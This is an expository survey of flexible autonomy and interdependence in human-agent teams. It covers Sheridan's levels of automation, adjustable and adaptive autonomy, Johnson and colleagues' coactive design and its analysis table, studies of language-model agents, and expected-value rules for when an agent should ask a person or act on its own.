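# Flexible autonomy and interdependence: how people and software agents share decisions

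## What it means for a person and an agent to share decisions

In flexible autonomy, a person and a software agent share decisions, and the proportion that the agent makes without the person can change during the work. The agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, either entirely within a computer or by steering a robot. Engineers have built such arrangements for cockpits, warships and office calendars, and are now designing them for software teams. Researchers study flexible autonomy in robotics, artificial intelligence and human factors (the study of how people work with machines), and they often use the same words for different things.

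Jennings and colleagues illustrated the idea in 2014 with an imagined disaster. A team of drones has orders to photograph one district and to leave the emergency responders alone until it has finished. The drones search on their own, but one requests a person's help to manoeuvre in a tight space and get a particular view of a building. Another interrupts a responder because it has found something that seems worth the responder's attention. As the operation grows to hundreds of people, the coordinators leave more of the planning to software, but they change the plan when they notice that the software's estimate of how tired the responders are is wrong.

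Jennings and colleagues called such systems human-agent collectives. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, summarise the idea: people lead at some times and computers or robots at others, and both pursue their own goals as well as common ones. The disaster scenario is a design sketch, so it can't show that such a team would perform well, but it illustrates how many separate decisions one job contains, including who flies the difficult manoeuvre, who revises the plan and whether a photograph justifies an interruption. The drone has to make the last decision because responders can't judge whether a finding deserves their attention without first giving it some.

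### Ability and permission

Decision authority is the right to settle a particular decision, and it may include the right to overrule somebody else's choice. Autonomy is harder to define. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, surveys about thirty years of definitions and finds two recurring ideas: self-sufficiency, an agent's capability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Autonomy can therefore mean what an agent is able to do unaided or what it is allowed to decide. The drone in the tight space has reached the limit of its ability, whereas the drone with the important photograph is able to send a message but may not be allowed to.

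Goodrich and colleagues also put a number on ability. Take every course of events that a robot's program could produce within a time limit, and call this set its behaviour potential, BP. Some of those courses pass through a goal state; they form its success potential, SP. The ratio of their sizes,

fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|,

measures how far the robot can get by without help. Their example is a thermostat that has 20 minutes to cool a room. If the air conditioner is powerful enough, every course of events ends in success and the ratio is 1. So the thermostat never needs anyone, although it can do almost nothing. And nothing in the ratio records who is entitled to switch it off.

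Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They define five levels by the user's role, which ranges from operator, who gives the commands, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who only watches. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) builds on this framework and describes the two mismatches it allows. An agent with few tools and no supervision has high autonomy but can do little, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback can do a lot but has low autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which cannot measure how much involvement an agent requires from its user.

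Permission can also be divided into kinds. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) separates four kinds of authority that a member of a software team might hold: to carry out a task, to break it into smaller ones, to start new tasks unprompted, and to change the collaboration itself, such as by altering who takes part. In this metamodel, an agent's autonomy depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so the same agent can hold more authority in an early prototype than in a heavily regulated product. The paper proposes a vocabulary and illustrates it with a single tool for analysing software requirements, but the vocabulary fits the drones well. They may carry out the search and start an interruption, but nobody has authorised them to recruit a new responder.

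### Fixed divisions and the scale of automation

Designers used to divide functions between people and machines in advance. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes the traditional ways of doing this. A designer could give each function to whichever party performed it better, automate everything possible and leave the rest to the operator, or automate only where a machine cost less than a person. A famous list, edited by Paul Fitts in 1951, supported the first approach. It listed improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement as human strengths, and speed, force and tireless repetition as machine strengths. It also listed storing very large amounts of information for long periods as a human strength, which shows that such lists can become outdated.

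In Inagaki's view, a fixed division of tasks between person and machine has a more serious problem than becoming outdated, because even a correct comparison of their abilities holds only on average. An operator who outperforms the machine in the morning may not do so after long hours or under time pressure. In his example of an airliner, pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation during take-off, may hand over the vertical part in the climb, often hand over both in cruise and may take one back for the descent. A designer who had to assign each function permanently could automate neither, either one or both, and no airline could sensibly use any of these four designs.

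In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how operators control remote underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. They introduced a scale of levels of automation that describes such arrangements in finer detail. The simplified version that Inagaki reproduces has ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
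| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

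Assigning one level of automation to a whole system turned out to be too coarse. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can pick a level for each. Inagaki reports how a committee of the US National Research Council applied this to air traffic control. The committee wanted extensive automation in gathering and analysing information, where radar and weather systems already provided it, but wanted human controllers to keep making most of the decisions.

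The scale measures permission. Goodrich and colleagues point out that Sheridan's levels take a machine's ability for granted and specify who may start, stop or intervene in what it does. A feeble program can sit at level 10 and a brilliant one at level 4. (Critics such as Matthew Johnson would rather begin from the ways in which the parties depend on each other.)

A system can move between levels of the scale, and the idea of changing the division of work while it is under way is a few years older than the scale. Inagaki traces the idea to a 1974 project at the University of Illinois, in which William Rouse and others were trying to bring artificial intelligence into the cockpit. They found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Rouse later recalled asking why a function had to belong to only one performer when either could often do it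 acceptably. Designers then had to decide when each performer should carry out a function, as well as which functions to assign to it.

### Who sets off the change

In *Humans and Autonomy*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) sort systems largely by who or what can change the division of decisions between the person and the agent.

In an adaptive system, the software initiates changes in control. It monitors the surroundings or the operator's mental state, takes over functions during an overload or an emergency, and returns them when conditions are normal again. The operator keeps control of this process through a contract, agreed before the mission, that specifies whose decision takes precedence. Inagaki adds that adaptation needs a criterion, such as workload or performance. He imagines pilots who have prepared an automatic landing when a change of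 wind sends them to a runway that isn't equipped for one. They switch off the autopilot and fly by hand over mountains, under stress. Control has shifted to the pilots, but the shift wasn't a response to their condition and, if anything, came at a bad moment for them.

Barnes and colleagues use "adjustable autonomy" to mean that the person initiates changes in autonomy, at will, during the mission. For example, an operator might call a "play", a prepared software routine for an immediate tactical problem, much as a team captain would.

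Their third category, the mixed-initiative system, differs from the others because it is defined by a person and an agent sharing the same decisions in real time. Such a system can contain adaptive and adjustable parts. It also demands more of both the person and the agent, since each must have some understanding of what the other is trying to do. Barnes and colleagues wrote in 2017 that agents could still communicate with people only in primitive ways.

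The word "adjustable" can mislead because researchers use it in different senses. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) use "adjustable autonomy" for entities that vary their own autonomy, typically an agent that hands a decision to its user. Their agents, each called Friday, helped a research group reschedule meetings and order meals. Each Friday decided for itself when to consult its user, using planned sequences of handovers. This is close to the opposite of the Army researchers' usage, in which the user does the adjusting. It also differs somewhat from classic adaptive automation, in which the system takes over a decision because its user is overloaded, whereas a Friday hands one over because it is unsure where its user is or what the user wants.

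"Flexible autonomy" can serve as the general term for all of these, and "adaptive automation" for the cases in which the system triggers the change. "Adjustable autonomy" needs an attribution every time because researchers use it in different senses. For example, a drone that asks for help with a manoeuvre adjusts its own autonomy in Scerri and colleagues' sense, while a coordinator who overrides the plan adjusts the drone's autonomy in Barnes and colleagues' sense.

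### Final authority and the first move

The operator stays in charge in all the arrangements that Barnes and colleagues describe. They treat an agent as subordinate to its human supervisor, much as a soldier is to a commander, and every combat system as subject to ultimate human control. But they also recognize that a person cannot approve every action when events move fast or when one operator supervises many machines. They call this the conundrum of control, because the operator keeps authority but the agent may still have to take the initiative.

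Missile defence is an example of a compromise between human control and automation. When a missile approaches, the operator can override the automatic system until a critical time limit. After that, the system fires without waiting for the operator.

Accounts differ on whether the operator has kept final authority. Barnes and colleagues treat the case as divided authority within a scheme that the operator heads. Inagaki's reading of the ten-level scale is stricter. He holds that a person remains the final authority only up to level 5, where the machine needs approval before it acts. The missile defence matches level 6, where the machine acts unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. The disagreement is mostly about which decision is meant. The operator, or whoever wrote the system's rules, exercised real authority over the policy by deciding beforehand that silence would count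 as consent. But an operator who is still reading the screen when the time limit passes has exercised no authority over that particular missile.

The argument for letting a machine act without being asked rests on an observation by Rouse, quoted by Inagaki, that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for managing it. Having to switch on an aid gives an overloaded pilot one more task. Inagaki describes a combat aircraft system that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and takes over only if the pilot does not respond. It does not wait for permission because the pilot may be unconscious.

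But with weapons, a wrong first move can kill someone. Barnes and colleagues cite a 2012 US Department of Defense directive on semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned craft. If communications fail, such a weapon must not choose and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. Losing contact therefore narrows what the agent may do, though it might seem a reason to let the agent act for itself. A sensible rule about who moves first has to depend on whether acting or failing to act is more dangerous, which is why this case differs from missile defence, where inaction is the greater danger.

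### Acting together, and whether it helps

A person and an agent can share decisions by acting jointly or separately. In joint action, both contribute to the same decision or function, as when a lane-keeping system nudges the steering wheel while the driver is turning it. In separate action, each makes its own decisions, either at the same time as the other or in turns. Inagaki similarly distinguishes sharing control, where person and computer work on one function at the same time, from trading control, where responsibility passes back and forth. Whether an action counts as joint or separate depends on how finely one divides the task. In Inagaki's terms, a driver who steers while the computer controls the speed is sharing the function of driving, but if steering and speed are treated as separate functions, one party controls each.

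Whether combining a person with an AI is useful depends on what the combination is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines two tests. There is human augmentation if the two together do better than the person alone, and human-AI synergy if they do better than either one alone.

One experiment that they recount shows that augmentation can occur without synergy. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews and saw the AI's prediction for each one. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. The help made people 14 percentage points more accurate, which is augmentation, but the pair was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone, so there was no synergy. Participants also classified pictures of birds, with the same design and an equally accurate AI. In that task, people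 alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI's help 90%, so there was both augmentation and synergy.

A company that reports only the first comparison could truthfully advertise the hotel system as a success. The first comparison is sometimes the right one, though. As Vaccaro and colleagues note, law, ethics or safety may rule out leaving a task to the AI, and then nobody can choose to use the AI alone. The fair baseline therefore depends on what the AI is allowed to do alone as well as on how well it performs.

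Researchers rarely apply the stricter test. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating collection of experiments on generative AI, includes 1,955 measured effects that compare a person working with AI to a person alone. Only 171 of these come from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The test also can't be applied to some joint work. If neither the drone nor the responder could get the picture of that building alone, neither has a solo score to compare with the team's.

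## Why interdependence is said to require flexible autonomy

When a drone and a responder can get a picture only by working together, they clearly depend on each other. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and other researchers, several of them at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, argue that shared work is full of such dependencies, many of them easy to overlook. In their approach, which they call coactive design, designers study these dependencies first and use the findings to guide how much an agent does by itself.

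### From capacity to interdependence

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues begin by defining a single agent's capacity as everything it must itself have to perform an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources. A robot that fetches cans of soda must be able to find the refrigerator, open it and recognise the right can. It also needs enough battery charge for the trip and, if somebody wants the drink within 30 seconds, enough speed. An agent is dependent if it lacks any capacity that the activity requires in the given context, and otherwise independent. A robot that is independent when charged can therefore become dependent as its battery runs down.

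Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. When a train carries cargo, the cargo car needs the engine to pull it, and the engine needs the car to hold the cargo. If nobody wanted cargo moved, the engine could leave without the car, and there would be no interdependence to manage.

A relationship that solves one problem usually creates another. A guide dog makes up for a blind person's inability to see the way, but the person then has to control where the dog leads, a problem that exists only because of the dog. Johnson and colleagues call this process cascading, in which a dependency prompts a relationship that brings new dependencies, and those may need relationships of their own. Much of the later argument depends on this step. If it is right, a designer who gives an agent a task also gives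 somebody the job of directing the agent.

Dependencies can be hard or soft. A hard dependency must be met for the activity to go ahead. A soft dependency is an opportunity for help that isn't required but would make the work faster, better or more reliable. For example, a colleague might mention that it has started to rain or that he is running late. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the handling of soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones, but they give no measurements.

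### The older theories behind it

Johnson's group assembled this account from several disciplines. In 1967, the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three types of interdependence. In the pooled type, each unit contributes a separate part to the whole, like drones photographing different streets. In the sequential type, one unit needs another's output, and in the reciprocal type, each needs the other's. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues find these types useful but incomplete because they all concern products. A team may also work badly without progress reports, for example, which aren't products of the task.

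The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley wrote in 1959 that each member of a pair has some power over the other, which limits how freely either can use it. Johnson's group took from them the idea that interdependence is about relationships. The group took its definition of coordination, the management of dependencies between activities, from Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston (1994).

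Malone and Crowston had listed common dependencies, such as shared resources and the link between producer and consumer. Johnson and colleagues reduce the list to two basic kinds, resource and temporal. Let activity A run from its start, A₀, to its end, Aₙ, and let activity B produce something, x, that A needs. Then A has a resource dependence on x, and also a temporal one:

Bₙ → A₀,

which means that B must finish before A can start. To these they add soft dependency and monitoring dependency. Whoever is waiting for x needs some way of finding out that x is ready. Someone waiting for a lift can watch the doors or listen for a bell, but the bell works only if the lift has one. A need to monitor can thus put a demand on the party at the other end, which may have to make its progress visible.

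The idea of joint activity comes from the linguist Herbert Clark. In a joint activity, what one party does depends on what the other does over a sustained series of actions. His example compares playing a piece of music solo with playing it as a duet. The notes may be identical, but a duettist also has to listen, anticipate and adjust. This is a problem for robot designers, because a machine that performs a task well alone may have none of the abilities it needs to perform the same task with someone else.

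### Why handing decisions back and forth is not enough

The critics agree with Inagaki that a fixed division of work is a mistake because the best performer changes with time and situation. They credit adjustable autonomy and related approaches with recognising this, but object that these approaches still treat the problem as one of assignment. Johnson and colleagues cite March, Simon and Guetzkow's observation that "problems of coordination are eliminated" if one takes the assignment problem literally, but those problems remain in actual work.

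*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes a computer that looks up possible actions when a person asks for them, selects one when asked, informs the person in time to stop it, and then acts. If the designer lets the computer go straight from finding the options to selecting one, this is a modest step up on a scale of autonomy, but the person can no longer decide when selection starts or see the options. If she knew something that made the computer's third choice the best one, she would have no occasion to mention it. The designer can repair this, perhaps by displaying the options for a few seconds, but this requires the computer to show something new and the person to watch for it.

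A change in who decides therefore alters what everyone else must know and do. Parasuraman and colleagues, who were proponents of levels of automation, also wrote in 2000 that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Klaus Christoffersen and David Woods called the belief that automation merely replaces human activity the "substitution myth".

Johnson and colleagues plot agents on three axes. Two are the familiar senses of autonomy, self-sufficiency and self-directedness. The third, which those senses leave out, is support for interdependence, or how well the agent helps those who depend on it and copes with its own dependence on them. Adjustable autonomy moves an agent only along the self-directedness axis. An agent could be highly capable and have full permission to act, yet still work badly with others. They remark that a completely autonomous human with no skill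 at joint work would be a "useless pariah".

The argument that interdependence requires flexible autonomy depends on a further premise, that capacities vary and fail. If a robot recognises obstacles on most days but not all, and only the robot can recognise them, the system will stop on the bad days. It should have a second way of doing the job, and moving between the two is flexible autonomy. Without that premise, the parties can depend on each other heavily and keep the same roles throughout, much as a guide dog and its owner do. Sometimes the analysis leaves only one workable role. In the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, for example, Johnson's team found that no operator could help a robot keep its balance across a half-second network delay.

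According to this argument, changing the level of autonomy is not enough by itself. Before a decision passes to the agent, someone has to work out what the person must still be able to see and influence. Before it passes back, someone also has to work out what the person needs to have been following in the meantime.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues sort these needs under three headings, each of which applies to both parties. Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status and knowledge visible to others, and being able to notice and interpret what they make visible. Predictability means acting in ways that others can rely on when they plan, and taking their likely actions into account. It can come from a prior agreement, a model of the other party, or a display that shows the next movement. Directability means being able to influence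 the other party and to accept influence. It covers direct orders, suggestions, and warnings expected to change what the other party does.

Johnson and colleagues find all three at issue in a field study of scientists remotely operating a robot in a desert. Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen reported that the scientists could have solved problems if they had seen the robot carry out its commands. The scientists were also unsure why the robot made certain decisions, and in some situations only the robot could act. As the robot's autonomy increased, lack of transparency became the biggest problem.

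More of each quality isn't always better. A person who receives every detail of an agent's state may miss the important one. The aim is to provide as much as the chosen relationships need, so a designer has to know what those relationships are.

### Working through the analysis table

Designers use the interdependence analysis table to find interdependencies. Its left-hand columns break the task into subtasks and list the capacities each requires. The columns to the right set out alternative teams, each with one performer and one or more supporters. The designer colours every cell, and a colour means something different for a performer than for a supporter.

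| Colour | Performer's cell | Supporter's cell |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Help could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Help is required |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

A robot that can lift 50 pounds is rated orange for lifting a heavier load, and a robot with no way to open a door is rated red for opening one. Any supporter's cell that isn't red marks a possible relationship, which is hard if the cell is orange and soft if it is yellow or green.

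Johnson and colleagues apply the table to a robot that Terrence Fong described in his 2001 thesis on collaborative control. The robot navigated by itself but could ask a person questions, such as whether the things ahead were rocks or whether it could drive through them. If no answer came in time, it decided alone. The subtask in the table is avoiding obstacles. The robot can do this, but it is not fully reliable at interpreting whether an obstacle is passable, so its cell for interpretation is yellow. A person can make that interpretation more reliable, so the supporter's cell is also yellow. Two yellow cells indicate a soft relationship, which the designer may support or ignore.

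If the designer chooses to let a person help the robot judge obstacles, the design has to meet three requirements. The robot must make the obstacle observable, because the person cannot judge it without sensing it. The robot must be directable, so that the person's judgement can change what it does. It must also be predictable, so that the person can count on it to ask before it proceeds. Fong's solution was a handheld computer that displayed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question. Other designs would have met the same requirements, and Johnson and colleagues admit that choosing among such designs is likely to remain more an art than a science.

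Fong's arrangement is also a small example of flexible autonomy, since the robot makes more of the decisions whenever the person is silent. Assigning a single level of autonomy to the whole robot would leave out most of this, because the robot controls the driving throughout while the person judges one object.

The designer then has to check how each new mechanism affects the other relationships. Johnson's team once automated a grasp by replaying recorded movements, which removed the operator's chance to verify a grip that the robot could not verify itself.

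Because the table is a document for designers, a running system can't consult it. Johnson and his colleagues later developed joint activity graphs, which put the same kind of analysis into a form that software can read. A graph represents an activity as a node with its subtasks as nodes beneath it, and records how the subtasks fit together. In Fong's case, avoiding obstacles would be one node, with sensing, interpreting and steering below it. Software can use the graph to track who is working on which part, which gives it some basis for judging when one party's progress matters to another. The graph still relies on the designer's breakdown of the task, so any dependency that nobody thought of will be missing from it, as it would be from the table.

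### The dispute over levels of automation

Johnson and colleagues presented coactive design in opposition to the ten-level scale, and their 2011 article lists six problems with the scale. Some concern the ordering. A computer that filters the options before anyone sees them may have the most influence over the decision, even though finding options seems a lesser task than choosing among them. Others concern scope. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their scale for a single elementary decision, but later researchers applied it to whole systems. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, for example, were fully autonomous on the course but could not have gone out to get groceries. Johnson and colleagues also object that levels give designers no guidance, so a designer can only build one version, try it, build another and compare.

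Sheridan would have accepted some of this. He remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and his later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, notes that the original paper was never intended as design guidance. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since a scale of permissions can describe a system accurately without being a method for designing one.

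David Kaber made the stronger defence of levels of automation, opening a debate in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Jamieson and Skraaning report his case in order to reject it in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Kaber acknowledged that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but held that levels are handy, that they are the best thing researchers have to offer designers, and that nobody should discard them before a replacement exists. He wanted finer-grained models, and he noted that SAE, the car industry's engineering body, had adopted a taxonomy of driving automation. Christopher Wickens, who co-authored the 2000 model, also defended the framework. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of its trade-off model can answer some of Kaber's worries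 about its use in design.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply mainly with evidence. In 2014, a well-known pooled analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that the degree of automation predicts performance, workload and awareness. Only four of its 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared those four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators. In routine work, performance rose with the degree of automation in one of the five experiments, fell in another and showed no relation in three. They conclude that levels of automation may predict results for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but not for complex work.

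According to a US aviation report, several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels of automation, found that cockpit functions don't fall into a single order, and changed their policies to let pilots choose suitable combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the concept of levels useful, and nobody said yes. These anecdotes prove little by themselves, but they agree with the data from experienced operators.

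None of this shows that coactive design should replace levels. Jamieson and Skraaning welcome teamwork as one consideration but warn that fixating on any single construct, including teamwork, also closes off design options. In 2011 Johnson and colleagues said that interdependence has "a great deal of predictive power", but they supported the claim there by analysing an example, which is a lower standard of proof than the one levels have failed to meet. Levels and interdependence can also coexist. Mica Endsley, who studies operators' awareness of their situation, used a US road safety agency's levels from 0 to 4 in a 2018 talk, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, to frame the question of how best to combine people with autonomous systems. Levels are a tolerable shorthand for who may do what, and the case against them is strongest when someone uses them to predict how well a system will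 work.

### What counts as help, and what it costs

Soft interdependence is the most distinctive part of the theory and also the most loosely defined. Johnson and colleagues extend it to any information that a task doesn't require but that could alter the recipient's behaviour, which excludes very little. An observer can always find some exchange that helped a successful team, or one that should have happened in an unsuccessful team, so the claim about good and great teams would be hard to refute.

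The 2014 definitions aren't fully consistent either. They define dependence as lacking a required capacity, but describe soft interdependence as not stemming from any lack of capacity. Read strictly, a soft dependency therefore isn't a dependence. One could fix this by counting an agent as dependent if it lacks the capacity to do the task as well as it could with help. But nearly everyone is dependent in that sense, so the distinction between dependence and independence would lose most of its use.

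The table makes the idea more testable. A yellow cell is a claim that one named party can make one named capacity of another more reliable, and an experiment could show it to be false. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) sets a stricter test. It defines interdependence as an action by a giver and a later action by a receiver, connected by an object. The pair counts as constructive only if the object ends in a state that the goal requires and the exchange doesn't loop. Two cooks who pass an onion back and forth are not cooperating by this test. The definition also excludes help that passes no object, such as a warning to watch one's step.

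Even real help has to be worth the time it takes to send messages and the attention it takes to read them. In 2004 Gary Klein and colleagues, including Bradshaw and Feltovich, published ten challenges for making automation a team player, the last of which is limiting the time and effort that joint activity takes. Johnson and colleagues concede in a footnote that they don't address this challenge directly, saying only that their analysis directs designers to the places where help is most likely to be worthwhile. The table has no column for time or effort. In the group's pilot study of all-human teams collecting coloured blocks, some 60% of the messages were updates about progress or the surroundings. The researchers took this as a sign that the updates were important, but it equally shows how much communication the arrangement required.

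The table also lacks a colour for help that makes the result worse. This happened in the experiment on fake hotel reviews, where people who saw the AI's predictions did worse than the AI alone. A designer who lets the AI decide and asks what a person could add would have to choose among red for no help, orange for required help, and yellow or green for an improvement. Designers could discover the harm only in the later stage of the method, when they evaluate what they have built.

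### When the agent can do the whole task

If an agent has every capacity that a task requires, then by definition it has no hard dependence on others. If it is also reliable, the premise about unreliable capacities no longer applies. Johnson and colleagues would dispute that such an agent is possible, because they hold that robots, like their creators, will always be imperfect. They also hold that teamwork can sometimes rescue an autonomous system from a failure when more autonomy cannot. These claims are a good reason to be cautious about any particular machine, but they are weaker as a general law, because a person's help is also imperfect and the person will not necessarily be right when the agent is wrong.

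Rare failures give a better argument. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) describes what Endsley calls the automation conundrum, in which people who supervise an automatic system grow complacent, trust it too much or get bored, and more so as the automation improves. The supervisor of an agent that can almost always do the whole task is therefore the least prepared for the exception. If a person is to remain responsible for catching failures, observability and directability matter more as the agent improves. The same facts would also support removing the supervisor where law and ethics allow it.

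A second reply concerns what counts as "the whole task". *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that can access its user's calendar and email and make any change to either. Moving a routine appointment may be fine and cancelling an important meeting may not, but the agent can't always tell which is which because it doesn't know its user's priorities. Knowledge counts as a capacity in coactive design, so the agent is still dependent even though it can operate every tool.

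In their last reply, Johnson and colleagues point out that people are usually the intended beneficiaries of a robot's work and will want to understand and influence it, even where nobody needs their skill. That seems right, but it changes the argument from what makes a team effective to what people are entitled to. An agent could meet this demand by being open to inspection and correction, without working any better.

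So for a fully capable agent, the case for interdependence shrinks to soft help that is worth the effort, supervision of rare failures, and people's claim to a say. Whether there is any such help to give depends on the task. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, are more confident. They want developers to make intelligent systems competent at teaming, which they present more as a way to decide which AI capabilities to build, and how, than as one further capability. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) goes further, arguing that if earlier, simpler agents already needed ways to set expectations, negotiate control and repair failures, more capable ones need them more urgently. That inference holds for agents that do larger and riskier things, but it is less convincing for an agent that does the same small task as before and has merely stopped making mistakes.

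### Applying the argument to language-model agents

Language-model agents take instructions in ordinary language and act through software tools, so they can join in almost any office task. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) argues that success with such agents depends significantly on coactive design, but says this is difficult to put into practice because a system needs sophisticated models of shared context and must coordinate in real time.

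Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, built an agent that works in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps, and shows each of its steps on a canvas that the user can edit at the same time. Ten professional designers tried it. They could anticipate the agent's next step, and one began collecting reference images for the following section while the agent was still working on the current one. Most wanted to step in and demonstrate a change directly. When they did, the agent sometimes misread or undid their edits because it could not tell them from its own, and the designers became reluctant to intervene again.

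Coactive design requires observability, predictability and directability to run in both directions. The designers could observe the agent and predict it fairly well, but the agent could not observe them, and this made it hard to direct. Son and colleagues then built a second agent, Cleo, which tracks what the user does and judges whether an edit should change its plan or is separate work. Twelve designers used it over two days, and in about a third of 255 turns they worked at the same time as the agent. Some finished subtasks that the agent had not reached, changing the division of labour without a formal handover. These were exploratory studies of how designers take part, so they can't show that the resulting designs were better.

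Researchers have begun to measure whether people regard an agent as a good partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) bases its questionnaire scales on joint activity theory, which attributes successful teamwork to common ground, directability and each party's ability to anticipate the other. Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share, and coactive design uses the relationships between the parties to decide what knowledge they need to share. Questionnaires record impressions, so a fluent agent might score well with a user who has misunderstood what it is doing.

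Authority is often the least explicit part of these systems. Mirsky and colleagues observe that users typically specify the result they want from a long workflow but say much less about which decisions the agent may make along the way. Connecting several agents through a common protocol doesn't settle who is responsible for a subtask or what should happen if an agent can't deliver. Repeatedly asking the user for approval becomes a burden, and handing a decision to a person who lacks the time, context or expertise to make it helps little. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that software record responsibilities and outstanding commitments alongside the state of the work, so that a failure leads to coordination instead of just another call to the model.

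Predictability may be the hardest of the three qualities to provide. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that an open-ended agent is uncertain in several ways. It revises its course of action while carrying it out, its fluent explanations may have little evidence behind them, and it can change between sessions when its developer updates the model or it accumulates memories of the user. What a person has learned over several weeks about when to trust the agent may stop applying without the person noticing any change. Lou and colleagues warn that the person can then lose substantial oversight while still sharing an understanding of the situation with the agent. Their argument is conceptual, but it identifies a problem that the 2014 method handles badly. The colours in an analysis table record what each party can do at the time of the analysis. Johnson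 and colleagues expected the table to evolve with the design, but when the agent changes after the design is finished, somebody would have to keep recolouring the cells.

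## Models of when an agent should hand over a decision

A completed interdependence analysis table shows a designer where a person's judgement would help a robot, but the robot still needs a rule for deciding when to ask for it during the work. Since the late 1990s, researchers have often written such rules as comparisons of expected value, which is the average of a choice's possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

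### A single choice between asking and acting

In the simplest rule, the agent chooses once between deciding for itself and handing the decision to a person. Let Q(A) be the expected value of the agent's decision, Q(H) that of the person's, and C the expected cost of interrupting the person. The agent should ask if

Q(H) − C > Q(A).

Scerri and colleagues trace this kind of rule to *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999). That paper is about email alerts and doesn't discuss who should make a decision, but it does explain how to calculate C. An interruption costs more or less depending on what the user is doing, and the software can't be sure what that is. It therefore averages over the possibilities:

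C = Σ c(F) · p(F | E),

where F is a state of attention, c(F) is the cost of an alert in that state, and p(F | E) is the state's probability given the evidence E. The evidence included the user's calendar, the program on the screen, mouse and keyboard activity, and sounds in the office. Suppose an alert costs 10 points during focused writing and 1 point during browsing, and the software puts the chance of writing at 30%. The expected cost is then 3.7 points. If the message loses 2 points of value for every hour it goes unread, and the user would otherwise look in three hours, an immediate alert is worth 6 points and the software should send it.

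Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) extends this reasoning from alerts to actions. His program LookOut read the email the user had opened and estimated the probability, p, that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. It could open the calendar and draft the appointment, ask first, or do nothing. Each option had one value if the user wanted the service and another if not, and LookOut weighted these values by p and 1 − p.

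Suppose that doing the right thing without asking is worth 1, doing the wrong thing is worth 0, and asking the user first subtracts 0.2 whatever the answer. If p is the probability that acting is right, then acting is worth p on average, doing nothing is worth 1 − p, and asking is worth 0.8. LookOut should therefore do nothing if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act if p is above 0.8. If the user is busier and a question subtracts 0.4, LookOut should ask only if p is between 0.4 and 0.6. If a question subtracts more than 0.5, LookOut should never ask.

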